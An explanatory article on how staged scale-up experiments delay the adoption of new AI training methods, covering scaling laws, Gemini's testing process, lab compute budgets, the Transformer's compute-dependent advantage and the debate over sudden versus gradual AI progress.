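# How staged scale-up experiments delay the payoff of new AI methods

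## From an idea to a frontier model

AI laboratories usually test a new training method on a small model first, then on progressively larger ones. They then combine it with their other changes since the last release before committing months of computing to it in their largest model. This series of increasingly large test runs is a scale-up ladder. A method's lag is the time between its first successful test and its use in a leading model. Both bear on an old dispute about whether a major discovery would change what AI systems can do almost at once or gradually, over years.

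### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time so that the model's output better fits a body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A laboratory's largest training run at a given time is its frontier run. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI (2026) also estimates that the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, some 10,000-fold in all.

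Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything that follows, which can include training the model to follow instructions or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

The usual measure of pretraining is loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the one that actually comes next. A loss of 2 means that the correct one typically got a probability of about 14 percent.

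Loss falls with compute along a fairly regular curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-b)

Here C is training compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. A sets how far above E a small run ends, and b sets how quickly that excess shrinks as compute grows. With invented values of E = 1.5, A = 2 and b = 0.1, and C in units of 10^18 FLOP, a run of 10^18 FLOP (C = 1) ends at a loss of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. A run ten thousand times larger ends at 1.5 + 2 × 0.398 = 2.30. At 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the Grok 4 figure, the loss is 1.5 + 2 × 0.158 = 1.82. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining excess.

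A better method also lowers loss, so researchers can express its value in compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of a 2x gain, which halves the compute needed. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x. On the invented curve, a 2x gain at 10^22 FLOP would lower the loss from 2.30 to 2.24, a small difference to detect in a test run.

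The gain can also change with compute. Suppose a new method has the same floor E but A = 2.4 and b = 0.12, so it starts out worse but improves faster.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 0.16x |
| 10^22 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 1.0x |
| 10^26 | 1.82 | 1.76 | 6.4x |

A laboratory that tested this method only at 10^18 FLOP would reject it. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such gains as scale-dependent and notes that most published estimates of AI software progress either assume there are none or lack the data to detect them.

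### The steps

The route from an idea to its users runs roughly as follows.

1. Small test. A researcher trains two small models, one with the new method and one without, and compares their losses.
2. Larger tests. The team repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and checks whether the gain holds, shrinks or grows.
3. Combination. The laboratory adds the method to the other changes it has accepted, since two methods that each save compute may overlap or interfere.
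4. Frontier run. The laboratory pretrains its largest model with the combined recipe.
5. Post-training. Staff turn the pretrained model into something that people can use.
6. Evaluation. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure the model's abilities and test it for dangerous ones.
7. Release. The company opens the model to customers or the public.

Google's Gemini team has given its own account of these steps. A new post-training method can take a shorter route because a laboratory can apply it to a model it has already pretrained.

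The larger tests are worthwhile because small ones can make a method look better or worse than it would at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An example of the opposite error is multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a model needs while it processes text. Researchers tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and according to Josephson its benefits were not apparent at first. It later became a standard part of large models such as PaLM and Falcon.

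Josephson's team at the University of Chicago looked for the same pattern by training a 165-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with several well-known methods added. Three methods that work at any size (layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. Multi-query attention gave no gain in training. The biggest gains in the literature, 10x to 50x, came from methods whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute, above all the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The experiment covered only one small model size, so the team relied heavily on its reading of earlier papers to sort methods into the two groups.

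Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could improve itself, has objected that laboratories might extrapolate from small experiments without running everything at full size. Josephson partly agrees but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Extrapolation can limit how large the experiments must get, but laboratories still need to test new methods at increasing scales.

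Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. A company that follows others should in principle need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has already worked. Epoch AI checked this against the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research computing to final runs than OpenAI, as expected, but Z.ai did not fit the pattern.

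### How long a frontier run takes

The frontier run is one step on the list, but it takes months. An Epoch AI staff member, commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that recent large runs often took up to 90 days and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Josephson reports that the final run of the largest Llama 3.1 model used 30.84 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 14,000 chips running continuously for 90 days.

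Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 large language models released after 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. If the trend continues, training time reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies about seven and a half months for a frontier run in December 2026. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for when training time reaches 8.6 months runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of several months.

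The 8.6 months is also Epoch AI's estimate of the longest run worth doing. If a model must be ready on a fixed date, a longer run does more computation but has to start earlier, with worse methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length d delivers effective compute in proportion to d·e^(-rd), which is largest when d = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware, per dollar, 1.35x a year. That makes r = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 a year, and 1/r about 0.71 years, which is 8.6 months. The calculation also assumes that the recipe is fixed once the run begins. If so, a pretraining method that is proven even a week too late has to wait for the next run.

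### Sudden jumps or smooth progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, expects a few deep insights to produce sudden jumps. He makes the case in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat log. His main example is human evolution. A modest number of genetic changes separates humans from chimpanzees, yet only humans can build nuclear plants. He infers that there are places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Precursors do not reassure him, because a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not aircraft that flew 80 percent slower. In his picture, an exciting result leads a company's board to put $100 million into a larger version, and he sees no reason why that version should then need five years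 to get anywhere interesting.

Yudkowsky was answering *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects continuous improvement. By this he means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Anyone able to raise the money for a world-changing system could have raised half as much six months earlier for a slightly weaker one, and profited from it. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano adds that models improve fairly smoothly with each doubling of scale, and that the first version of a technology tends to arrive somewhat before the technology is a big deal. Smooth progress could still be fast, and Christiano can imagine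 AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that.

In the 2018 blog post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, the economist Robin Hanson draws on the history of innovation in general to argue that most of the value in most fields comes from many small innovations. He calls progress lumpy when it instead arrives in a few large packages, and he allows for exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. He argues that one large advance, like DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, should shift expectations about AI no more than one large earthquake shifts expectations about earthquakes, though two in a row would count for more. As a test, he proposed checking whether citations in machine learning are unusually concentrated on a few papers, as they should be if progress in the field were unusually lumpy. He later added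 that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field and not its size, which would weaken the test. Lumpiness worries him partly because a team that found a large advance might leap far ahead of the rest.

The history of AI methods does not settle the matter. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute the steady rise in efficiency largely to the accumulation of many incremental changes. Josephson's survey instead attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to methods that need large scale, nearly all of them the Transformer and its derivatives. *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may explain much of the measured progress, which complicates both accounts. Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between counting innovations and adding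 up their gains. Most of the changes researchers make are small, but one or two may still have supplied most of the total gain.

The scale-up process suggests how Yudkowsky could be right about ideas while Christiano and Hanson are right about products. An insight may come in an afternoon, but nobody can be sure of its value until larger runs confirm it. Genewein and colleagues argue that even the superiority of a whole new approach to AI may become visible only at sufficient scale, which takes considerable further work and investment to reach. If so, even a large insight would reach the world gradually.

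### Delay, shrinkage and spreading

"Gradually" can mean three different things. Suppose a laboratory finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10x, and we plot the efficiency of the laboratory's best released model over time.

If scale-up only delays the method, the full 10x arrives in a single model, say eighteen months after the discovery. The step on the graph comes later but is as tall as it would have been without the tests. If several methods are first used in the same frontier run, their gains can combine into a taller step than any of them would have made alone.

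If the jump shrinks, the whole gain still arrives in a single model, but it is only 3x. The gain might have faded at larger sizes, or overlapped with savings the laboratory had already made. In either case, the small test overstated the gain, and the difference will not appear later.

If the 10x jump is spread over three releases, the first might gain 2x from the method, the second a further 2x and the third a further 2.5x. Together these multiply to 10x, but no single release adds more than 2.5x. A scale-dependent gain would arrive gradually even if the testing process didn't spread it out. The new method's gain in the table grows in proportion to C^0.2, so if frontier compute rises fivefold a year, the method's advantage rises about 1.4-fold a year for as long as the curves hold.

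Only a spread-out jump makes progress smoother while keeping the whole gain. Laboratories seldom publish everything needed to tell which of these happened to a real method: the date and size of its first successful test, and the gain in each later model that used it.

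## How Google's Gemini team tests an idea at rising scale

In a February 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, two of the three leaders of Google's Gemini project described how their team chooses which new ideas to use. Dean is Google's chief scientist, and Shazeer co-invented the Transformer. They said the team filters ideas at small, medium and larger scale, then adds a group of those that remain to the recipe for the next model.

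### Small tests

Dean likes to vet 100,000 ideas on a problem at 1/1000 of full scale. Shazeer dreams of waking up with an idea, programming it and seeing the first results within a day. He thinks this is achievable at small scale if researchers have a simple code base they can copy and modify. Dean added that an experiment might then take an hour or two rather than two weeks. Most ideas fail, and Shazeer put the chance of success at 2 percent even for an idea that a brilliant researcher feels certain about.

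Dean did not specify what the 1/1000 measures, and the total compute depends on it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If each test uses a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, 100,000 tests use as much as 100 frontier runs. If the model and the training text are each a thousandth of full size, each test uses a millionth of the compute, and all 100,000 use a tenth of a frontier run.

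The second reading fits better with tests of an hour or two. A final run like Llama 3.1's takes about 31 million chip-hours. A millionth of that is 31 chip-hours, or about 16 chips for two hours, while a thousandth would occupy more than 15,000 chips for two hours. But Dean made the two remarks separately, and they may not describe the same kind of test.

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from the open-source AI company Hugging Face, gives a full budget for a much smaller model, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. The main small test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on eight chips for about a day and a half. This took 288 chip-hours, about a thousandth of the 276,480 used in the final run. The team also tested changes on the full-size model with 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) instead of the final 11 trillion.

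In Hugging Face's experience, a team can confidently reject a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one. Rejecting changes based on small-model results is risky because the team could discard methods that help only larger models. Hugging Face was unlikely to encounter such a method because it was building a small model on a well-tested design.

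### Why gains fail to combine

The team combines ideas that still look good after it has scaled up each one separately. Shazeer told the interviewer, as an offhand estimate, that these improvements fail to work well together 50 percent of the time. Dean pointed out that the team never tries to combine most ideas, because their first results are too weak. So the 50 percent applies to improvements that have already passed individual tests.

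One reason is that methods can overlap. Two methods that each give a 2x compute-equivalent gain would give 4x together if they were independent. But suppose one deletes duplicate passages from the training text and the other skips passages the model already predicts well. Deleting the duplicates leaves much less to skip, so the pair might give only 2.2x.

Combining methods can also require new settings. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. If two methods both make the steps larger in effect, each may work alone at the old learning rate, but using them together may cause training to overshoot. Dean's own example was a better way of handling video, which might interact with a new way of updating the parameters, perhaps more for video than for other data. Such a problem may need only a new learning rate, but the team has to do more runs to work that out.

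Some bundles of ideas improve results less than expected even though the ideas don't interfere with each other. A researcher who tests hundreds of ideas and keeps those with the best results will keep some that were merely lucky. The gains from those lucky ideas shrink when the team retests them, whether alone or together.

Twenty ideas form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, too many to test them all. Hugging Face recommends adding one successful change at a time to the baseline and testing the next change against the new baseline. This reveals conflicts with the changes already accepted, but the tests have to run one after another. Dean described combining several promising changes and debugging the combination if it performs badly, which saves time if the changes work together but makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

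Shazeer also said that every researcher wants their own invention in the final model, but that complexity slows the system down and adds risk. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for Gemini 3, made the same point late in 2025. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* quotes him as saying that the team has "a certain budget of complexity" and often gives up some performance for a simpler version of an idea. Perhaps 150 to 200 people work on Gemini's pretraining from day to day, and a complicated change can get in the way of many of them. So a method may pass all its tests and still go into the model in a weaker form. Part of the gain is then lost rather than delayed, at least for that model.

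### One run at full size

Dean hopes that automated search, steered by researchers, could make exploring ideas 100 times faster. Shazeer replied that experiments at the largest scale would not speed up, because they are "N = 1 experiments", meaning a sample of one. Unlike a small test, a frontier run has no matching run without the change to compare it with. If the result looks odd, Shazeer said, the approach is to put brilliant people in a room and have them stare at it until they understand why. Dean thought that more and better hardware would help.

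Faults in a large run often don't produce odd-looking results. Shazeer listed possible faults such as flawed data or numbers stored with too few digits, and Dean added a faulty machine that corrupts the updates. According to Shazeer, all of these "just make the model slightly worse", so the team may not know that anything has happened. Dean's explanation was that neural networks tolerate a bad setup and learn to work around it. Training keeps adjusting the parameters to reduce error, including error that a fault has introduced. Updates that are partly wrong can still point in a useful direction on average, so the loss keeps falling but ends higher than it should.

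A bug can have a tiny effect on the final loss. On the previous section's invented curve, where a run of 10^26 FLOP ends at a loss of 1.82, a bug that wasted half the compute would raise the final loss by about 1 percent, to 1.84. The team would need a very accurate forecast of the loss to notice. Shazeer added that a bug occasionally improves the model, and the team then learns something new, because it never had the budget to test that change at scale.

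SmolLM3 had a fault of this kind. The software divided the model's layers among several chips, and each chip should have started with a different random seed. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes a bug that gave every chip the same seed. The model kept learning but performed worse than expected, and the team restarted training from the beginning after 1 trillion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter tests could not have exposed the bug, because each chip in those tests held a complete copy of the model. Debugging and the restart took 46,080 chip-hours, a sixth as much as the main run.

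### An illustrative ladder

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the size of the final run, which is about the same as Llama 3.1's. A laboratory has 12,500 chips and 1,000 ideas. The team runs each idea once on the first rung and compares the results with a shared baseline. One idea in ten passes. Of those, one in five passes the second rung, which leaves 20 ideas, or Shazeer's 2 percent.

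On the third rung, the team sorts the 20 ideas into four bundles of five. Two bundles fail, in line with Shazeer's estimate. The team repairs and reruns those two, then tests all 20 ideas together, for a total of seven runs in three rounds.

| Stage | Runs | Chip-hours per run | Total chip-hours | Length of one run | Calendar time | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 1, single ideas | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.0 million | 1 day | 10 days | 10% |
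| Rung 2, single ideas | 100 | 90,000 | 9.0 million | 6 days | 30 days | 20% |
| Rung 3, bundles | 7 | 900,000 | 6.3 million | 20 days | 60 days | 50% at first try |
| Frontier run | 1 | 30 million | 30 million | 100 days | 100 days | n/a |

The second rung takes about half of the test compute, but the third takes 60 of the 100 days of testing. More chips would shorten the first two rungs, because their runs don't depend on one another. On the third rung, the team needs the results of one round before it can start the next, and many of the chips are already idle. Extra chips would help there only if the team could spread each run over more chips.

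The route takes 200 days from the first test to the end of the frontier run. It would still take 160 if automation made the first two rungs instantaneous. This timetable is optimistic because it assumes that both repairs and the final combination succeed on the first attempt. If each of those three runs had a 50% chance of failing, all three would succeed only one time in eight, and every extra round would add 20 days.

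Compute is much more sensitive to the pass rates. A second-rung run uses 30 times as much compute as a first-rung run, and a tenth of the ideas get one, so the second rung uses three times as much in total as the first. If only one idea in 50 passed the first rung, the second rung would use less compute than the first. However, a stricter first test would discard more of the methods whose gains appear late. To keep all of those methods, a laboratory could give all 1,000 ideas a second-rung test, but this would take 90 million chip-hours, as much as three frontier runs. Testing all 190 pairs of the 20 survivors on the third rung would take almost as much compute as six frontier runs. Researchers disagree about how small a test can be and still be trustworthy.

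### Experiments and final runs

In this example the frontier run takes 62 percent of all the compute. SmolLM3's main run took 63 percent of its budget, and the rest went to over 100 small tests, the debugging and the restart. The two figures are close partly by luck, and the share is much lower at the leading companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of final runs at 9.6 percent for OpenAI, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. To match OpenAI's share, the imaginary laboratory would have to run about 15 such ladders of smaller tests for every frontier run.

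OpenAI probably didn't do quite that, because the other 90 percent also paid for basic research, generating artificial training data and models that the company never released. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not the number of operations the chips performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while people debug or wait for the next job, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

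The OpenAI figure depends on several assumptions. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute, and its accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024, which brought research and development to $5 billion. The press reports relied on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs, including a GPT-4.5 run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips.

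These uncertainties are large, but they don't overturn the result. If the research compute was $1 billion, the final runs' share rises only to about 12 percent. With the high estimates for chip count, run length and hourly price, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its 2024 total, and the way it divides that budget may have changed since 2024. The best later evidence comes from *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, a December 2025 podcast interview in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that more compute goes into exploration than into "training the actual artifact". That fits Epoch AI's estimate, though it would also fit a final-run share of 40 percent. Chen used "exploration" chiefly to mean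 the search for the next paradigm, which covers more than testing changes for the next model.

Chen also described how, every one to two months, Chen and a colleague rank about 300 OpenAI projects to guide how much compute each one gets. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (June 2026), Chen later described a narrower focus, with large amounts of compute for three to five bets from each part of the research organization. Managers also get flexible pools of compute for projects they believe in.

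Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works on the same problem. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, told an audience in 2026 that controlled experiments are hard to run because too many variables change at once. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, useful results go to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute.

Decisions like these take time that the illustrative ladder leaves out. If a project at OpenAI must rank well before it can move up a rung, an idea that just misses one review could wait up to two months for the next, unless a manager has spare compute.

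## The Transformer, whose advantage grew with compute

The Transformer is the best-studied example of a method that became more valuable as laboratories used more compute. A team based mostly at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most language models at the time were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. The first token of a 100-token passage can affect the prediction at the end only if some trace of it survives about 99 updates to that summary. In a Transformer, an operation called attention compares any two tokens directly. A Transformer can also process every token of a training passage at the same time, while an LSTM must finish one token before starting the next.

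### From translation to GPT-3

"Attention Is All You Need" first tested the Transformer on translation. The larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. It scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human's. The best earlier score was 26.4, from a group of models that together used more than three times as much compute. Even the smaller Transformer, which trained for 12 hours using 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, scored 27.3. The Transformer therefore had almost no lag in translation, because the first published version was also the best system in the field.

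General language models took longer. In June 2018 OpenAI announced GPT-1, a Transformer pretrained on a few thousand books. Other researchers had already pretrained LSTMs and adapted them to particular tasks, and OpenAI did the same with the Transformer. Training took a month on eight chips. OpenAI gives the compute as 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or about 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

GPT-2 followed in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says it was trained on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. He gives no FLOP figure, but this hardware suggests a total on the order of 10^21. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *GPT 2*.

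GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the 2017 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (larger translation model) | June 2017 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1x |
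| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 8.3 × 10^19 | 3.6x |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | roughly 10^21 | very roughly 50x |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | about 14,000x |

Part of this rise only brought Transformers up to the level of compute that rivals had already used. The rival that used the most compute in the 2017 comparison, a group of convolutional translation models (another older design), took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about as much as GPT-2.

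### The 22,000-fold estimate

Estimating the Transformer's share of later progress requires an estimate of the total. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a newer model performs as though it had more parameters and training text than it does, by a factor that rises at a constant rate. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly five to 14 months. That compounds to a reduction of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023.

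Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x, let alone 22,000x. Their approach also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the rate. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark scores instead of loss and found a higher but broadly consistent rate.

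In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's own gain at only 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x, or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. But their model assumed that the Transformer cut loss by the same percentage at every size, so the estimated gain could grow only slightly, from 6.6x at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2x at 10^25. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could change over time, and these fitted nearly as well. The historical record therefore doesn't show whether progress came from a long series of discoveries or from one discovery whose gain keeps growing, though a controlled experiment has a better chance of showing which.

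### Training the old and new designs side by side

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such an experiment at MIT. The figures here come from the 2026 revision. They trained three families of models:

- LSTMs with a single layer, following a strong recipe from 2017
- older Transformers, which resemble the original design
- modern Transformers, which differ from the older ones in four parts that researchers have since replaced.

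The models were all tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. Each trained on 40 tokens of web text per parameter, in passages of 128 tokens. A poorly chosen learning rate can make a good design look bad, so for each design the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitted a rule for the best rate. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

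To measure the compute-equivalent gain, the team first estimated the floor of the loss curves to be 1.9. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Extending the curves to typical 2017 training compute gives a gain of about 77x. Ho and colleagues cite a similar earlier measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute.

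The gain grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Excess loss, meaning loss above the floor, fell in proportion to C^(-0.067) for the LSTM and C^(-0.093) for the modern Transformer. A thousandfold increase in compute would thus remove about 37 percent of the LSTM's excess loss and 47 percent of the Transformer's. The older Transformer's exponent was -0.089, so most of the improvement over the LSTM's exponent came from the original design and very little from later changes.

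### Small gains that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues measured the later improvements by changing one part at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from applying normalization before each layer's main computation instead of after it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. AdamW, a popular rule for updating the parameters, gave a 1.67x gain over a simpler rule. A better way of encoding the order of the tokens gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x. Switching between common learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 percent.

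Multiplying the separate measurements by the gain from replacing the LSTM gives a predicted advantage of 21.7x for a modern Transformer over the LSTM. The measured advantage at the same loss threshold was 7.9x. The team attributes the gap to the way researchers choose the parts of a network to suit one another. An old part can perform worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for, so swapping it in exaggerates how much the new part contributes.

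Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, though. The four parts that separate the older and modern Transformers should together give 3.55x. They gave 1.33x when the team compared fitted curves, but 2.7x when it compared individual training runs. The second figure implies much less overlap between the parts, and the difference between the two methods is almost as large as the shortfall itself.

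### Bigger models or more text

The other large gain came from a better division of compute. With a fixed compute budget, a laboratory can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times larger under their rule and the training text only 1.9 times longer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for ten times the compute. Later work traced the error partly to the small models in the 2020 study and to its leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

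Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla scaling law was true and calculated how much compute a laboratory would waste by following the older rule. They didn't train models to test the correction. The two rules are almost equally good at around 10^20 FLOP, but the gap between them widens as compute grows. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's figure for typical compute in 2023, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

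Laboratories may never have followed the older rule closely. For GPT-3's compute budget, the study's version of that rule prescribes about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and correcting it would give a gain of about 11x under the study's formulas. OpenAI actually used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for which the same scaling law gives a gain of about 3x. That agrees with Ho and colleagues, who calculated 2x to 4x for the largest models of their time.

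With this correction included, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the total gain over the LSTM at 2023 compute:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to older Transformer, with the 2020 division of compute | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so a 10x gain counts as half of a 100x gain. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88 percent of the total. Most of the remaining 2.6x is an assumed 2x from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The total falls short of 22,000x by a factor of about 6.5. The team says this gap could come from better data, errors in the exponents or many small improvements it left out.

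### One discovery, years of gains

Suppose a method's gain is k·C^b, where C is the compute of the model that uses it. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^b a year. Gundlach and colleagues use this 4.1 estimate, which is for notable AI models generally and is a little lower than the fivefold growth of frontier runs.

The exponent b comes from the two scaling laws. If loss above the floor falls as C^(-p) with the old method and C^(-q) with the new one, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match the new one. The gain is this compute divided by C, so it is proportional to C^(q/p - 1), and b = q/p - 1. With p = 0.067 for the LSTM, b is 0.33 for the older Transformer and 0.39 for the modern one. The study reports that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew by about 63 percent a year, which corresponds to a b of about 0.35.

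| b | Growth in the gain per year | Growth over six years | Gain in a test at 1/1000 of full compute, if the full-scale gain is 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 10x |
| 0.2 | 1.33x | 5.4x | 2.5x |
| 0.35 | 1.64x | 19x | 0.9x |

At 63 percent a year, a gain of 77x in 2017 grows to about 1,400x by 2023 without any further discovery. Someone comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would see steady exponential progress in methods, although the cause would be one discovery and a growing budget. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that use mixture-of-experts. On their assumptions, the series improves by 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to a standard Transformer.

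The growth also depends on the budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a fixed 10^16 FLOP, all the progress in methods might yield only about a 20x gain, less than the 32x hardware gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

The last column of the table shows how this pattern can mislead a laboratory that tests methods at small scale. With b = 0.35, a method that would save 90 percent of the compute in a frontier run looks slightly worse than the old one at a thousandth of the size. The Transformer's gain was already 7.9x in very small models, though, so a small test would have badly understated its advantage but still shown an improvement.

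The original experiments also used little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than GPT-2's training run. The larger 2017 Transformer used a small fraction of GPT-2's training compute. Barnett's estimate counts innovations and doesn't measure how much each one saved, but it suggests that realizing the gain from a scale-dependent method often takes more compute than developing the method.

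When a method's advantage grows with compute, delaying its adoption makes the first gain from it larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, points out that a method worth 3x today might be worth 100x if someone discovered it years later, when training runs are much larger. The same arithmetic applies to a known method that a laboratory has not yet adopted. With b = 0.35, an 18-month lag about doubles the gain to the first model that uses the method. The laboratory misses the smaller gains it could have had in the meantime, and progress looks more sudden than it would have without the delay.

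### How far the numbers can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the experiment was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3. The extrapolation in compute is longer still. Epoch AI noted of an earlier version of the study that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 totals are for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more, so a small error in slope would produce a large error in the totals.

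Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. They kept the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured and made the gap 25 percent smaller or larger. The total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Ho and colleagues' 22,000x lies inside that range, but the range is so wide that the rough agreement between the two studies is weak support for either. The claim that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplied most of the gain holds up better, because it was true throughout the range.

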